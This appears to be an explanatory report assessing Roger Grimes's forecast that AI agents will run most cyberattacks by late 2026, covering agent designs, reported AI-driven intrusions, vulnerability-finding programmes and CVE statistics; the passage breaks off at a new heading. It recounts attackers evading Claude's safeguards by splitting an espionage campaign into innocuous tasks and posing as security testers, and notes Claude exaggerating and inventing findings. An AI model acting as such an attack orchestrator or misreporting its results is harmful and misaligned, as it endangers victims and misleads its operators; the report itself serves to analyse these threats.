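# Roger A. Grimes's forecast of good AI bots against bad AI bots

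## What did Grimes predict, and for when?

Roger A. Grimes, a computer security writer, forecasts that AI agents will take over the work of attacking and defending computers. He calls the attackers' agents bad bots and the defenders' agents good bots. He wrote about the idea in 2018, and in November 2025 he predicted that it would happen by the end of 2026.

Grimes began fighting computer viruses in 1987 with the antivirus pioneer John McAfee and later worked for Microsoft and the security companies Foundstone and McAfee, according to the biography in his May 2026 conference slides, *How AI Impacts Patch Management*. He also spent twenty years as a penetration tester, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how. He wrote a weekly security column for the magazines InfoWorld and CSO from 2005 to 2019, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Roger A. Grimes*. He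 now advises KnowBe4, which sells defensive AI agents and staff training against online deception, so his employer has a commercial interest in the forecast.

Grimes (2026), in *[Arms Race] Hackers Use AI. Here's Why Defenders Must Too*, called himself an "AI realist" and wrote that he does not think AI will "kill us all". In *Roger Grimes*, an episode of The Security Champions Podcast recorded in early 2026, he said that audiences rated his talks lower when he left out the frightening stories about AI. He now opens with one and spends the rest of the talk on what he considers realistic.

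### The terms

Suppose that a hospital runs its appointments on a program with a flaw that lets a stranger read its files. The flaw is a vulnerability, and code that makes use of it is an exploit. The program's maker learns of the flaw, announces it on a Monday and releases a patch, which is a corrected piece of the program. The flaw also gets an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Such an entry is a CVE, and the yearly count of CVEs is the usual measure of how many flaws come to light. An attacker reads the announcement, works out an exploit and uses it on Wednesday, so the time to exploit is two days. If the hospital installed the patch on Tuesday, the attack fails. If it was waiting for the weekend, the attacker gets in. An attacker who had found the flaw before any patch existed would have held a zero-day, and the hospital would have had nothing to install. (A flaw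 that researchers find first is "previously unknown" here, to keep the two apart.)

An attacker can also get in through social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. Its most common form is phishing, for example an email that seems to come from the hospital's IT department and asks a nurse for her password. Grimes says in *AI Attacks Are Coming in a Big Way Now!* (2025) that 70% to 90% of attacks involve social engineering and about a third involve exploited vulnerabilities. Some attacks involve both.

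An AI agent, or bot, is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools with little human direction. A defender's agent at the hospital would detect the missing patch, make a backup and install the patch on its own. An attacker's agent would search the internet for hospitals that had not yet installed it. For larger jobs, an orchestrator divides the goal among specialised agents and directs them. In *Agentic AI Ransomware Is On Its Way*, Grimes (2025) compares the orchestrator to a construction manager who hires the plumbers and electricians for a house. He calls an AI tool that finds and exploits vulnerabilities a "hackbot", whether attackers or defenders run it.

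Much of the forecast depends on two further terms. An attack is AI-enabled if AI does any part of the work, even if a chatbot only writes one phishing email. An attack is autonomous if AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps after a person sets the goal.

### From 2018 to the change of mind

Grimes wrote in CSO's *The future of computer security is machine vs machine* in March 2018 that most computer security would be "good bots versus bad bots, completely automated" in the "very near future", and that the industry was almost there. But he also wrote that purely automated defence would not arrive "for a long, long time", because no product had managed to stop people from making bad security decisions. Training people might have to continue "possibly forever".

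The bots in that column were simpler than today's agents. Grimes had in mind cloud services that would manage the security settings of all their customers' computers and push out changes within hours of a new threat, and bots that would search a company's network for misconfigured machines. He expected that attackers would then have to automate at least as much as the defenders, and that whoever had the better AI "will ultimately win". Seven years later he still expected the contest to be a couple of years away, which is a reason for caution about his timing.

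In *Win The AI Wars To Enhance Security And Decrease Cyber Risk*, published in April 2023, Grimes (2023) expected phishing to become more common and more sophisticated. He gave no date for a contest between good and bad bots. He favored combining AI with people, writing that "AI + humans beat AI alone every time." Many people had feared that criminals would gain most from ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Grimes replied that defenders had long used machine learning themselves.

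Through these years, Grimes ended his talks on AI by reassuring the audience. He said AI attacks were coming, but anyone in the room who was hacked that year would be hacked by the same old methods. People laughed and sighed with relief.

On 10 March 2025, in *Autonomous Agentic AI-Enabled Deepfake Social Engineering Malware is Coming Your Way!*, Grimes (2025) described malicious software made of cooperating agents and wrote that good bots would fight bad bots and "the best algorithms will win". He wrote "This is what will happen" but gave no year. On 30 April, at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, he told theCUBE (2025), a technology interview programme, that "two years from now" it would be good AI bot against bad AI bot, which pointed to the spring of 2027. (The programme's transcript prints part of this answer under the name of a host, Dave Vellante, but the next speaker credits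 the point to Grimes.) On 16 May he expected agents to run ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, "this year or by 2026". On 10 July he told readers that by the next year, "for sure", AI would be the main way they were attacked.

The change was mostly in social engineering. Grimes had been following contests in which human con artists and AI chatbots tried to persuade people to reveal information. The humans won in 2023 and again in 2024, but the second win was so narrow that one audience gave the losing bot a standing ovation. The bots won in 2025. Grimes (2025) reports in *The Rapid Advancement of Malicious AI Is Changing Cyberdefense Forevermore* that they were 24.8% more likely than humans to get personal information from their targets.

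Deepfakes, meaning faked audio and video of people, improved over the same months. In a $25 million fraud that Grimes dates to 2024, every face on the video call except the victim's was fake, but the criminals had recorded the clips beforehand. They had no clip to answer a question the victim asked, so they ended the call and blamed the connection. In early 2025 Grimes and his colleagues watched a website make a user appear to be a celebrity in real time. Within months a chatbot could use the faked face and cloned voice to hold a conversation, which he says made him withdraw the reassurance. He also cites hackbots, which had begun to beat people in contests for finding vulnerabilities. Looking back in February 2026, he placed the turning point between March and July 2025.

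Grimes bases the 2026 date on a rule of thumb. In his experience, well-meaning researchers are the first to show how a new AI technique could do harm, and the technique appears in the tools criminals buy six to twelve months later. Chatbots overtook human con artists at the start of 2025, so the tools would need until about 2026 to catch up. The rule rests on a few years of observation, and at RSAC he put the lag at "about a year or two", which would extend the date into 2027. Because the rule is about what criminals' tools can do, it supports the expectation that most attackers will have AI available much better than the expectation that AI will run most attacks from start to finish.

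### The deadline

On 5 November 2025 Grimes wrote that he now tells audiences that "by the end of 2026, most hacking attacks will be driven by AI". He also predicted that good bots against bad bots would be "the status quo" by then, about four months earlier than the date he had given at RSAC. He added, "If I'm off by timing, it won't be by much."

He repeated the forecast in varying words through the first half of 2026. Grimes (2026), in *New Book! How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses*, wrote on 13 February that 2026 would be the year most malicious hacking moved "from human hands to AI bots" and to increasingly realistic deepfakes. The new book, his sixteenth, covers both AI and quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. The security manager Ben Rothke, in *Ben's Book of the Month* on the RSAC site, says it is about 350 pages long and has a mainly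 practical focus.

Grimes's forecast concerns only attacks carried out by AI, not attacks against AI systems, such as hidden instructions that trick a chatbot into leaking data. While writing the book, he found so many attacks against AI that he gave them a separate chapter from attacks by AI. Grimes (2026) remarks in *So Many AI Attacks, It Made Quantum Seem Easy* that most news about new attacks involving AI is about attacks against it. Such news would therefore not support his forecast.

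On 10 March he wrote that 2026 was the year hacking became "mostly an AI-enabled endeavor". Two weeks later, Grimes (2026), *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, added the forecast about CVEs in its title. A webinar followed on 28 April and the conference slides in May. The latest source for his views is an interview page, SecurityMetrics' *The Autonomous Hacker* (2026), updated on 10 July, where the company's introduction calls the "hacker in a hoodie" a relic of the past. No title in KnowBe4's *Roger Grimes*, an undated list of his recent posts, suggests that he has changed the deadline.

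### Which claims carry the date

Grimes tends to treat "AI-enabled", "driven by AI" and "AI bots" as one forecast. They ask for very different things to happen.

The easiest claim to satisfy is that most attacks will be AI-enabled, and both the November article and the March post give 2026 as the date. By Grimes's own figures, this was close to true of phishing before he set the deadline. In July 2025 he reported that criminals had used AI tools to craft 82.6% of phishing emails, a figure from Egress, which belongs to KnowBe4. If that figure is right, this version of the forecast needed little more than for other kinds of attack to become AI-enabled too.

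"Driven by AI" is harder to interpret, because Grimes never defines it. He comes closest in the November article, where he describes "AI-driven responses", in which a person writes the prompt and starts the scam, and the AI then decides what to say and ask. If most attacks worked like that, most would be more or less autonomous. But a few paragraphs later he restates the forecast as "by 2026 most hacking will be AI-enabled", which is a much smaller claim. His February wording is closer to the larger claim, since he also wrote there that hackers would be "phasing out human involvement".

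Grimes (2026) dates the autonomous version of his forecast in a webinar recording whose title begins *KnowBe4*, predicting that by the end of 2026 "most hacking will be these automated AI agents". He immediately gives the same deadline for a weaker claim, that most social engineering and most exploitation of vulnerabilities will be AI-enabled. Because he uses both terms side by side, he cannot have meant "automated AI agents" as a loose way of saying "AI-enabled".

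His slides from May make this a little less clear. One has the line "Most hacking will be fully autonomous hackbots" under the heading "At Least to Mid-Term Years". This could mean that hackbots will take over only in the medium term, which would postpone his forecast, or that they are taking over now and will remain dominant at least until then. The second reading fits the rest of the slide better, because the other entries (more vulnerabilities, more victims) are trends he already saw under way. He gives no date for a further step, in which the bots need no one to start them. On another slide, he writes that "one day" attacks will "just run themselves", and in the November article people are still there "to initiate the bots".

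Grimes makes a separate prediction about the contest itself, in which both attackers and defenders use agents. He predicts only that it will be "normal" by the end of 2026, which is a weaker claim than saying it will account for a majority of attacks. If most organisations still patch by hand, the prediction could fail even if attackers have switched entirely to agents.

Grimes also doesn't say whether "most" means most attempted attacks or most successful ones, and the choice could change whether his prediction holds. He cites a finding by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing, which aims a tailored message at a chosen person or group, made up less than 0.1% of email attacks but 66% of successful compromises. If agents took over only spear phishing, they would account for almost no email attacks but about two thirds of the successful compromises.

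## How would the attacking bots work, and do they now carry out most attacks?

In March 2025 Grimes described how an attacker's bots would divide up the work of a break-in. He wrote that almost every malicious program at the time was a single piece of software, and he expected teams of cooperating agents to replace these programs.

### The design

A director agent manages the team. A search agent looks for targets that fit the attacker's criteria. An analysis agent then studies each target, sends a research agent to find out more and decides how to proceed. To get in, one agent finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, and another deceives people. Once inside, a mapping agent works out the quickest route from the first computer to the one that holds what the attacker wants, a job that free tools already automate. Other agents steal the data or money and hide the intrusion. The rest update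 the team's members and encrypt their messages and code so that security software doesn't recognise them. Grimes listed these eleven roles off the top of his head, so the design is only a sketch.

Stu Sjouwerman, the founder of KnowBe4, described a very similar team of agents in SC Media's *How 'Agentic AI' will drive the future of malware*. If one tactic fails, the agents try another, such as phoning a target who has not answered a message.

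In Grimes's example, a hacking group, perhaps working for a government, wants to steal cryptocurrency, so it sets the goal and releases the bots. The bots search web pages, social media and blockchains (the public records of cryptocurrency payments) to find out who holds large amounts. They then check the targets' devices for vulnerabilities. If they find one, they write an exploit for it, and if they find none, they try deception instead. If the first device doesn't lead straight to the money, the bots devise further attacks, with new code if necessary, until they reach it. A separate agent may then clear away the traces. A human criminal could do every step, and Grimes says the bots are "just automating and making faster" what hackers already do, but here software chooses the victim and the way in.

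Two months later, Grimes applied the design to ransomware. His agents would work out how to make the most money from each victim and might attack the same victim several times. They could begin by mining cryptocurrency on its computers, then steal passwords for later attacks, then copy data to use as leverage, and lock the files last, if at all. They would also handle the payment and the unlocking. Afterwards they would compare how the attack went with how it could have gone, and update themselves.

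This self-review is the most speculative part of the design. Grimes (2026), in *[Arms Race] Hackers Use AI. Here's Why Defenders Must Too*, pointed to a malicious program called PROMPTFLUX that was starting to alter itself to escape detection. He also expected malware to test several scam messages and keep whichever fooled the most people, without input from the hacker, but he wrote that "This is not happening yet".

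People would have little to do in this scheme. In July 2025 Grimes imagined a hacker giving the bot only "a starting prompt" that specifies the type and size of company to rob and which bank account to empty. The bot then picks the companies and does the rest. In the March design, people launch the early versions and later versions launch themselves. Grimes expected some of those to get out of control and do more damage than anyone intended, as the first internet worms did.

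### Where his figures come from

Grimes supports the forecast with several statistics, and most of them measure something narrower than he suggests.

Grimes's claim that AI chatbots are 24.8% more likely than people to extract personal information probably comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells training against phishing. His *If You Think Social Engineering Is Bad, It's Going To Get Worse* (2025) gave the figure as 24% "in one contest", and the same rounded number appears in Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). Hoxhunt had an AI agent produce 70,000 simulated phishing emails for users of its training platform, and 2.78% of the recipients clicked the link, compared with 2.25% for emails by its human experts. The AI's rate was about 24% higher, or about five extra clicks per thousand emails. The test measured clicks rather than disclosure of personal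 information, and it involved no conversation with a chatbot. One of the agent's two tasks was to improve emails that people had written, so part of its lead may come from human work. Still, only four months earlier the agent had been slightly behind the humans, at 2.1% against 2.3%.

The contests that Grimes follows test conversation more directly. KnowBe4's *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* describes what appears to be the one the AI almost won. In 22 minutes of phone calls, the bots obtained 17 of the items on the contest's list. The human team obtained 12 in the same time but won on points, 1,500 to 1,450. More recent evidence supports Grimes more strongly. KnowBe4's *AI Chatbots Are More Effective at Building Trust Than Human Scammers* (2026) reports a test in which a chatbot outperformed people, by some measures, at the trust-building stage of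 a romance scam, which can take a human scammer months. Grimes's general point, that AI can now deceive people about as well as a skilled human can, is better supported than the 24.8% figure.

In May 2025 Grimes wrote that 75% or more of phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals buy to run their scams, include AI as a feature. His likely source is a count by KnowBe4's subsidiary Egress, which found that 74.8% of kits "referenced AI" and 82% mentioned deepfakes, according to KnowBe4's *New Report Reveals a Rise in Phishing Attacks* (2024). A reference to AI is weaker evidence than a working feature, since sellers of criminal software, like other sellers, have reason to mention AI in their advertising. In July Grimes said that the count was of advertising, but he gave the share that mentioned AI as 82%, which was Egress's figure for deepfakes.

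Grimes relied most on a figure from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scams that used AI stole 4.5 times as much as scams that did not, he wrote in March 2026, and "that one fact alone" meant that most hackers and scammers would use it. Chainalysis studied only cryptocurrency scams. It looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, as Investment Executive explains, so a scammer who used a free chatbot would have counted as not using AI. Operations with such purchases took $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for the others. But they also made 35.1 transfers a day against 3.89, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. That is about nine times as many transfers, so each one brought in roughly half as much if the operations lasted equally long. AI may have let those scammers reach more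 people, or large operations may simply be more likely to buy AI tools.

### From a prototype to real break-ins

The security company ESET found samples of a program it named PromptLock, which used a language model to write its code as it ran, on a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. In its original announcement that August, ESET (2025) said that it had not seen PromptLock in use and thought it was probably a proof of concept. Grimes was therefore wrong to write in November 2025 that ESET had announced "the first ransomware attack using AI", since no attack had taken place.

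Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues built PromptLock to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They uploaded the prototype to the scanning site themselves, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ESET added a correction on 3 September, two months before Grimes cited the case. PromptLock fits his rule that researchers demonstrate a malicious use before criminals adopt it, but it is not evidence that criminals had adopted this one.

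The other case he cited was a real attack. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its programming tool Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Claude searched for ways in, collected passwords during the break-ins and helped to decide which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

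As in Grimes's agentic ransomware, the AI worked out how to profit from each victim, but the criminal locked no files and instead threatened to publish the stolen data. People also directed the operation more than Grimes implied when he quoted a description of AI automating "almost the entire crime spree". That phrase does not appear in Anthropic's case study, and Anthropic later wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop".

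People did much less in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software used Claude as an orchestrator, much like Grimes's director agent. It divided each attack into small tasks for other agents, and each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

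In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimates that its AI, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps: moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further, and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. People were also needed because Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

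Some security specialists doubted the 80% to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic estimated it from the volume and timing of requests to Claude, and could not see work that the group did elsewhere. Even if the true share was lower, the campaign probably counts as autonomous because the agents carried out most of the steps, although people did more than give them a starting prompt.

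A year later, such operations had spread beyond one well-funded group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The attackers included spies, criminals and a lone political activist. None of the hacking involved Anthropic's most capable models.

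Several of Grimes's specialist agents have real counterparts in these cases. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until none did, much like Grimes's hiding and updating agents. The same group used AI to set up and send phishing emails. In a theft by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had a lead agent split reconnaissance among many other agents, and some of the research continued while the group's members were away. People still took part in the actual break-ins.

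Grimes expected agentic ransomware by 2026, and that also seems to have been about right. Microsoft's latest threat report describes AI automating ransomware attacks, according to Geller (2026) in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*. The later parts of the design, in which malware launches itself and learns from its own attacks, have no documented example.

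### How many attacks use AI in late 2026?

These cases show that autonomous attacks happen, but not how common they are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse".

The figures that come closest to measuring the share of attacks carried out by bots count any use of AI. KnowBe4 found that nearly 86% of the phishing campaigns it detected over six months involved "some sort of use of AI", according to The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026). Security MEA's headline, *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven*, changed "some sort of use" to "AI-driven". Grimes's forecast is hard to pin down because it shifts between terms in the same way. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a similar figure for ransomware, but a link to AI could mean anything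 from a translated ransom note to an agent that ran the whole attack.

The security company CrowdStrike reported in February that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). This doesn't show whether they now make up most attacks, because a doubling could take them from 2% of attacks to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

In the most recent official assessment, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agent software originally designed for security testing. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. The agency did not say what share of all attacks used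 AI, but the rise since September suggests that such attacks were not yet routine in the summer.

The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August also found AI making familiar attacks faster and more numerous without replacing them. Grimes's design would lead one to expect this. The use of familiar attacks also makes it harder to measure the share carried out by agents, because an attack by an agent can look much like one by a person.

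Nobody is in a good position to count the attacks that AI carries out. A victim can rarely tell from an email or an intruder's activity whether a person or an AI model was behind it. An AI company can see what people do with its own model, but not with a competitor's or with a free model on their own computers. The British agency names cheap open models as one reason for the rise. Attackers also use stolen accounts. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on other customers' access keys, so the traffic looked like theirs.

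Security companies see more attacks, but they count different things, and most of them sell protection against AI. For example, Egress reported that AI tools crafted 82.6% of phishing emails, while Hoxhunt estimated that AI wrote only 0.7% to 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024. Hoxhunt also cites a 2025 estimate of 12% from Mimecast, another security company. Different dates and filters may explain some of the gap. Different definitions may also contribute, because a criminal can use an AI-enabled tool to send an email that the AI didn't write.

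Grimes is probably right that most attacks are now AI-enabled, although the case depends heavily on his employer's numbers. He says 70% to 90% of attacks involve social engineering. If 86% of those use AI in some way, as his employer, KnowBe4, found for phishing campaigns, then 60% to 77% of all attacks are AI-enabled even if AI plays no part in any other kind. Using Mimecast's figure of 12% instead gives about 8% to 11%. But Mimecast's figure is more than a year old and covers only emails that AI wrote, so the higher range is more plausible for late 2026.

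Autonomous attacks are very probably still a minority. The high percentages all come from counts that would include a single AI-written email, and the best evidence of agents doing most of the work comes from cases Anthropic chose because they were unusual. The British agency's account suggests that autonomous attacks are spreading quickly. But becoming the majority by the end of December would mean overtaking ordinary phishing and every other kind of attack within a few months, and none of these sources reports anything close to that.

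## What happens when both sides use AI to find software flaws?

Attackers' agents search software for flaws to exploit, and defenders can use the same kind of search to find and repair them. Grimes expects defenders to run patching agents, along with threat-hunting agents that look for intruders the automatic alarms missed. Other agents would look for misconfigured computers, such as a file server that anyone on the internet can open, and correct their settings.

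Until recently, only people could hunt for threats, because the work takes reasoning. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, argues that AI can now do this reasoning, though "maybe not as well as a good human analyst".

### A patching agent, step by step

In his May slides, Grimes describes a patching agent that finds vulnerabilities, ranks them by risk, fixes them and tests the fixes. At the hospital described earlier, the agent would scan the computers continuously and compare their software with the catalogue of known flaws. It would rank each flaw by how dangerous it is and how much the hospital depends on the affected computer, so a flaw in the appointments program would come before one on a spare laptop. It would then install the patch and check that staff could still book appointments. If they couldn't, it would have to solve the problem or restore the backup.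 Grimes wants a person to approve critical decisions, and he warns against trusting the agent too early.

Deciding which flaws to fix first is hard. Grimes (2026), in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock*, would start with flaws that attackers already exploit, then move to those that score seven or more out of ten for severity. He thought a quarter to a third of flaws scored that high. In 2026 the share has been about half, or more than 51,000 flaws, according to the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). Attackers exploit only one or two flaws in a hundred, so an agent that followed the severity rule would work mostly on flaws that nobody attacks.

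In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies a narrower test (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). They must ask whether the computer is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether an attack could be fully automated, and how much control it would give the attacker. In the worst case, they have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

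An agent at a hospital can install a patch only after someone has written it. Before that, the software's maker has to learn of the flaw. AI has made the most difference at this step so far.

### How well does AI find and fix flaws?

In June 2025 a hackbot from the security company XBOW took first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a site through which companies reward people who report flaws. This was within the period Grimes calls the turning point, March to July 2025. But the ranking is based on points for accepted reports, which favours a bot that can search many companies' websites at once. It doesn't show that the bot could find flaws the best people would miss. When XBOW announced the result, it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, of which companies had resolved 130 and acknowledged another 303. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them.

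The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA held in August 2025, tested repair as well. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and seven teams' systems searched it without human help. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. In the same month, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found dozens of new flaws in open-source projects, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*.

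Much larger numbers soon followed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Within about a month the partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations.

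Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

Repair has been much slower. By 2 November the number of findings had risen to 37,966, and developers had fixed just 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and its comparison is too harsh. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked it against Anthropic's records, which show released fixes for 629 findings. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to developers, so developers had fixed about 12% of those. In May the share was about 6% (97 of 1,596), based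 on figures in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing else, and many open-source developers are volunteers. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October the company began offering projects a free scanning service, and projects that want reports immediately can get them unchecked, which leaves the checking to the developers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service, confirmed six as minor flaws and still had nine to assess.

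Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic reports that customers of another of its tools used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The agents Grimes expects can therefore already do much of the repair work, at least when the code's owner is ready to accept the fixes.

Attackers will soon have such models, if they don't already. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* points out that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available in May, comparable to Mythos. Another company reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models.

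### The forecast of 100,000 CVEs

On 24 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, Grimes predicted more than 100,000 CVEs for 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025. He put the current pace at 57,000 a year.

His forecast came true with more than a month left in the year. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 100,928 CVEs by 21 November. VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, as Cornelißen reports. If CVEs keep appearing at November's rate, the year's total will be about 124,000.

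Specialist forecasters were much further off. FIRST, an international association of security teams, gave a median estimate of 59,427 in February, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026), though its 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673 included Grimes's figure. In June it raised the estimate to only about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Even in September, experts expected 96,000, Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. Grimes published no calculation behind his number, so he may have been partly lucky. But he correctly expected AI to break the trend. The monthly count tripled from 5,650 in April to 17,004 in October.

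Grimes's explanation of his total is less convincing than the total itself. In the May slides, he wrote that half of the 100,000 would come from "what AI finds" and half from "what AI codes". This can't be literally true, because AI can find flaws in code that AI wrote, and those would belong in both halves. People also still find flaws in code that people wrote, which belong in neither half. Perhaps he meant that the two causes would contribute equally to the increase.

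The first cause has good support. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers says AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", Cornelißen reports. Glasswing accounts for little of this, since VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. Most of the AI-assisted finds must come from the many other researchers and companies that now search this way.

Nobody has shown that AI-written code accounts for anything like half. A CVE entry doesn't normally record who or what wrote the faulty code, and AI tools are finding many flaws in software that predates AI coding assistants. The security company Trend Micro (2026) lists AI-written code among the causes, but as one part of a general growth in software, and it also points to changes in reporting. The Linux project, for example, now gives a CVE to nearly every bug it fixes, whether or not the bug endangers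 anyone. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributes the unexpected growth in the first four months almost entirely to two organisations that greatly increased their reporting. So part of the rise to 100,000 comes from more thorough record-keeping.

### Are most of them zero-days?

In the title of his March post, Grimes also predicts that most of the new vulnerabilities will be zero-days. He wrote in the post that over 67% of "all publicly announced vulnerabilities" already were. Two days later, he correctly described the 67% as a share of exploited vulnerabilities. His source was the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how quickly attackers exploit new flaws.

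The two versions differ about a hundredfold. Attackers exploited fewer than 480 of the 48,000 CVEs of 2025, or under 1%. If 67% of those were zero-days, there were at most about 320, whereas 67% of all 48,000 would be about 32,000. Miravi reports in *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws for 2025, and 67% of that is about 280. Grimes corrected himself, but one of his slides in May again has the heading "Most Vulnerabilities Are Zero Days".

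He also guessed that attackers would exploit a larger share of CVEs, though he admitted that he had "no real support" for this. So far the share hasn't risen. CISA added 324 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 27 November, 45% more than by the same date in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). CVEs more than doubled over the same period, so the exploited share fell by this measure. By VulnCheck's broader measure, the share stayed at about 1.4%, so defenders have roughly twice as many exploited flaws to deal with as last year.

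Google's researchers found no flood of new zero-days either. Greig reports that they attribute this year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers who quickly use flaws that are already public.

### How quickly do attackers use a new flaw?

An attacker can learn about a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, because the changed lines usually point to the mistake. Grimes expects AI to do this comparison, write the exploit and start the attack automatically, which would leave defenders "hours to a day" to patch.

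Grimes's example is Copy Fail, a flaw in Linux that lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The flaw had existed since 2017, and a researcher using AI found it in about an hour. According to Schneier on Security, Linux's developers published a fix on 1 April 2026, but the security company Theori did not announce the flaw until 29 April. During those four weeks, anyone who recognised the fix's purpose could have worked out the attack, while most users had no update to install. Grimes says the discoverer went public for fear that an AI would work out the attack from the fix. Hundreds of millions of Linux installations were still unpatched.

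Grimes gives no evidence that an attacker's AI found Copy Fail this way. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" attackers use AI to analyse patches. They do report a case in which a defender's discovery helped attackers. A research agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement. Five more groups followed within the week.

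Grimes forecast in March that the average time to exploit, then under two days on the Zero Day Clock, would fall below an hour during 2026. By May the clock showed ten hours. The other averages for 2026 are longer. Recorded Future, a security company, says the average fell from 72 hours to 24, according to Carrier Management (2026). Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

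These figures can't all measure the same thing. If half of all exploited flaws take at least 80 days, the mean has to be at least 40 days, even if attackers exploit the other half instantly. The shorter averages must come from a more selective set of flaws or a different way of counting. All three fell, so Grimes is right about the direction, but none is close to an hour. A mean below an hour would be very hard to reach, because a single flaw that took 80 days would keep the mean above an hour even if attackers exploited 1,900 others instantly.

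There is also less sign of a general rush than these averages suggest. In July, The Next Web reported that VulnCheck had counted about 200 CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

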